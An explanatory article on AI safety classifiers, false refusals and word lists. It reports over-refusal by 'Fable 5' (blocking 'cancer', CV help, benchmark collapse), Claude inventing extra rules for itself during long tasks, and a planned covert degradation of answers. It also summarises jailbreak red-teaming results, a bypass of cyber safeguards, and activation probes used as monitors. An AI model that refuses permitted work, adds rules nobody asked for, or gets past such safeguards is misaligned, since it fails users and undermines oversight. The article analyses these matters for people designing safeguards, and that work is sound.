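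In a million harmless queries, false refusals would fall from 3,800 to 500. The 0.05% comes from a month-long "shadow" test of the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of all traffic that the system flagged. If so, it includes any correct detections, and the share of false refusals would be slightly lower.

For their experiments, the researchers set the threshold so that a classifier would refuse what they considered an acceptable share, 0.1%, of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They then paid people to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five.

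| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

These counts can't be read as miss rates, because someone might make thousands of attempts while developing one approach, and the counts exclude approaches that worked on only a few questions. The last row records a single success, and a second would have tied the final system with the two above it. The evidence that these three systems are better than the first is stronger than the evidence for ranking them against each other.

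Reading both sides of an exchange also helps with indirect descriptions. An output check that sees only "She closed it to freight and sold two piers" has almost no information about who the subject is. A classifier that has also read the question, "What did the mayor of Dunmarrow do about the harbour?", has a much better chance of identifying her.

Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic runs a lighter check first. If that check flags an exchange, the system passes it to a stronger check instead of refusing. The first check can therefore flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, as long as the second clears them. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second check. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. According to the United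 Nations University (UNU), it flags about 5.5% of exchanges.

A probe might be especially useful for recognising people, because the experiments on two-step recall found signs of unspoken names. But Anthropic's tests concern weapons, so they don't show whether a probe could detect a description of Ilse Varnholt.

An average false-refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. A chemist could have had a quarter of their questions blocked while the average across all users stayed well under 1%. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the errors seem to depend partly on how well the classifier understands chemistry.

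### Fable 5 and deliberate overblocking

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier threshold set very cautiously. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, the product usually sends it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. This is gentler than a fixed reply, but the user doesn't get the model they chose.

People began to complain within a day. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. It also lists a bug report from someone who couldn't get help editing a CV for a security job. Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn had already told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first.

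Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed the pattern, though not each complaint. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would produce many false positives, but thought the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Users would find it hard to distinguish a classifier this broad from a filter that blocks words such as "cancer".

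*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the safeguards disrupted independent benchmark tests. Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that the company chooses to block. With a wider margin, a disguised request has to look much safer to get through. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports complaints of this kind from software developers.

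The 99% applies to one known technique and says little about how often the classifier misses others.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to allow more harmless uses, then retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't give the miss rate before or after the change. Without those rates, we can't tell how much of the drop came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, and how much from letting more of both through.

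A classifier can also react to text the user never typed. Anthropic says the checks on its Opus 5 models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A page the user has never seen could therefore cause a refusal, much as the hidden "David Mayer" did in ChatGPT.

#### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had an invisible safeguard. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* explains that Anthropic planned to subtly degrade answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing rival models. After an outcry, the company replaced this with a visible switch to another model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that an invisible safeguard could be narrower and cause very few false positives, because people can probe a visible one. It nevertheless called the decision to make the safeguard invisible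 "the wrong tradeoff".

The claim about false positives is hard to check. Users can report a false refusal only if they notice it, so they would rarely complain about an invisible control even if it often made mistakes.

Some unwanted caution does not come from classifiers, so adjusting a classifier's threshold would not fix it. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that, during long tasks, Claude sometimes invents extra rules for itself and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. Anthropic found this in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 and suggested that users ask Claude to review the rules and drop any it no longer needs.

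### What a word list does well

A word list is a reasonable choice when the operator wants to stop a particular string. Suppose Dunmarrow's council accidentally puts a 40-character access key in the documents that its assistant searches. The key has no synonyms, and nobody can log in with a description such as "the key to the harbour database". An output check for the exact string will stop the assistant from printing the key in its usual form.

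False refusals are also practically impossible, because innocent text won't match the key by accident. If each of its 40 characters can be any of 62 letters and digits, there are 62⁴⁰, or about 5 × 10⁷¹, possible keys. The operator can store the key safely as a hash, because nobody can guess a long random key the way they could guess a name.

The list would still miss the key if the assistant spelled it backwards or put a space after every character, so the council should cancel the key and issue a new one. In the meantime, someone can add the old key to a list in a minute. Training a classifier to catch it would take longer and probably work less well.

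Lists are also easier to audit than classifiers. An operator can read every entry, run the list over last year's messages and see which ones it would have blocked. Adding an entry affects only messages that contain it, but retraining a classifier could change its decision on any message, so the operator has to test everything again.

As a quicker alternative to reading every response, Röttger and colleagues tried counting any response that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal. This method ranked the five model versions in the same order as the human readers had. But it counted a helpful answer from GPT-4 as a refusal because the answer began with sympathy for the user's dead hamster.

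They also tried using GPT-4 to judge the responses. It interpreted the hamster answer correctly, but it refused to classify 11 responses from Mistral because their content was too harmful. Matching responses against a list of phrases always produces a classification, though sometimes the wrong one.

### Combining a list with a classifier

An operator with both a name list and a classifier can have the product refuse whenever either one finds a match, which reduces misses but increases false refusals. Using the list only to decide which requests the classifier checks has the opposite effect.

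Suppose that a name list catches 60% of the 100 in-scope requests in the earlier example and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,900, while the classifier has the same 90% and 2% as before. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Misses | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| List alone | 40 | about 50 |
| Classifier alone | 10 | 198 |
| Refuse if either matches | 4 | about 247 |
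| Refuse only if both match | 46 | about 1 |

The errors probably won't be independent. The list misses questions that don't name Ilse Varnholt, and those questions are also likely to be harder for the classifier. If so, the true number of misses in the third row would be higher than four. Layers help most when they fail on different requests, as Anthropic found when its probe and separate classifier did better together than either did alone.

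The best way to combine the list and the classifier depends on the entry. A match on the leaked key should trigger an immediate refusal, because the key can hardly mean anything else. "Ilse Varnholt" could mean the mayor or the botanist, so a match should go to the classifier, which takes the rest of the question into account. Requests without the name should go there too, or the system will miss all the indirect descriptions that the classifier was meant to catch.

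The classifier also needs information about who was mayor. A small model may lack this information, since Dunmarrow's politics are unlikely to feature in its training data. The operator could supply a short profile of Varnholt with her offices, dates and best-known decisions. The profile wouldn't need an entry for every wording, as a list of descriptions would, but someone would still have to keep it up to date.
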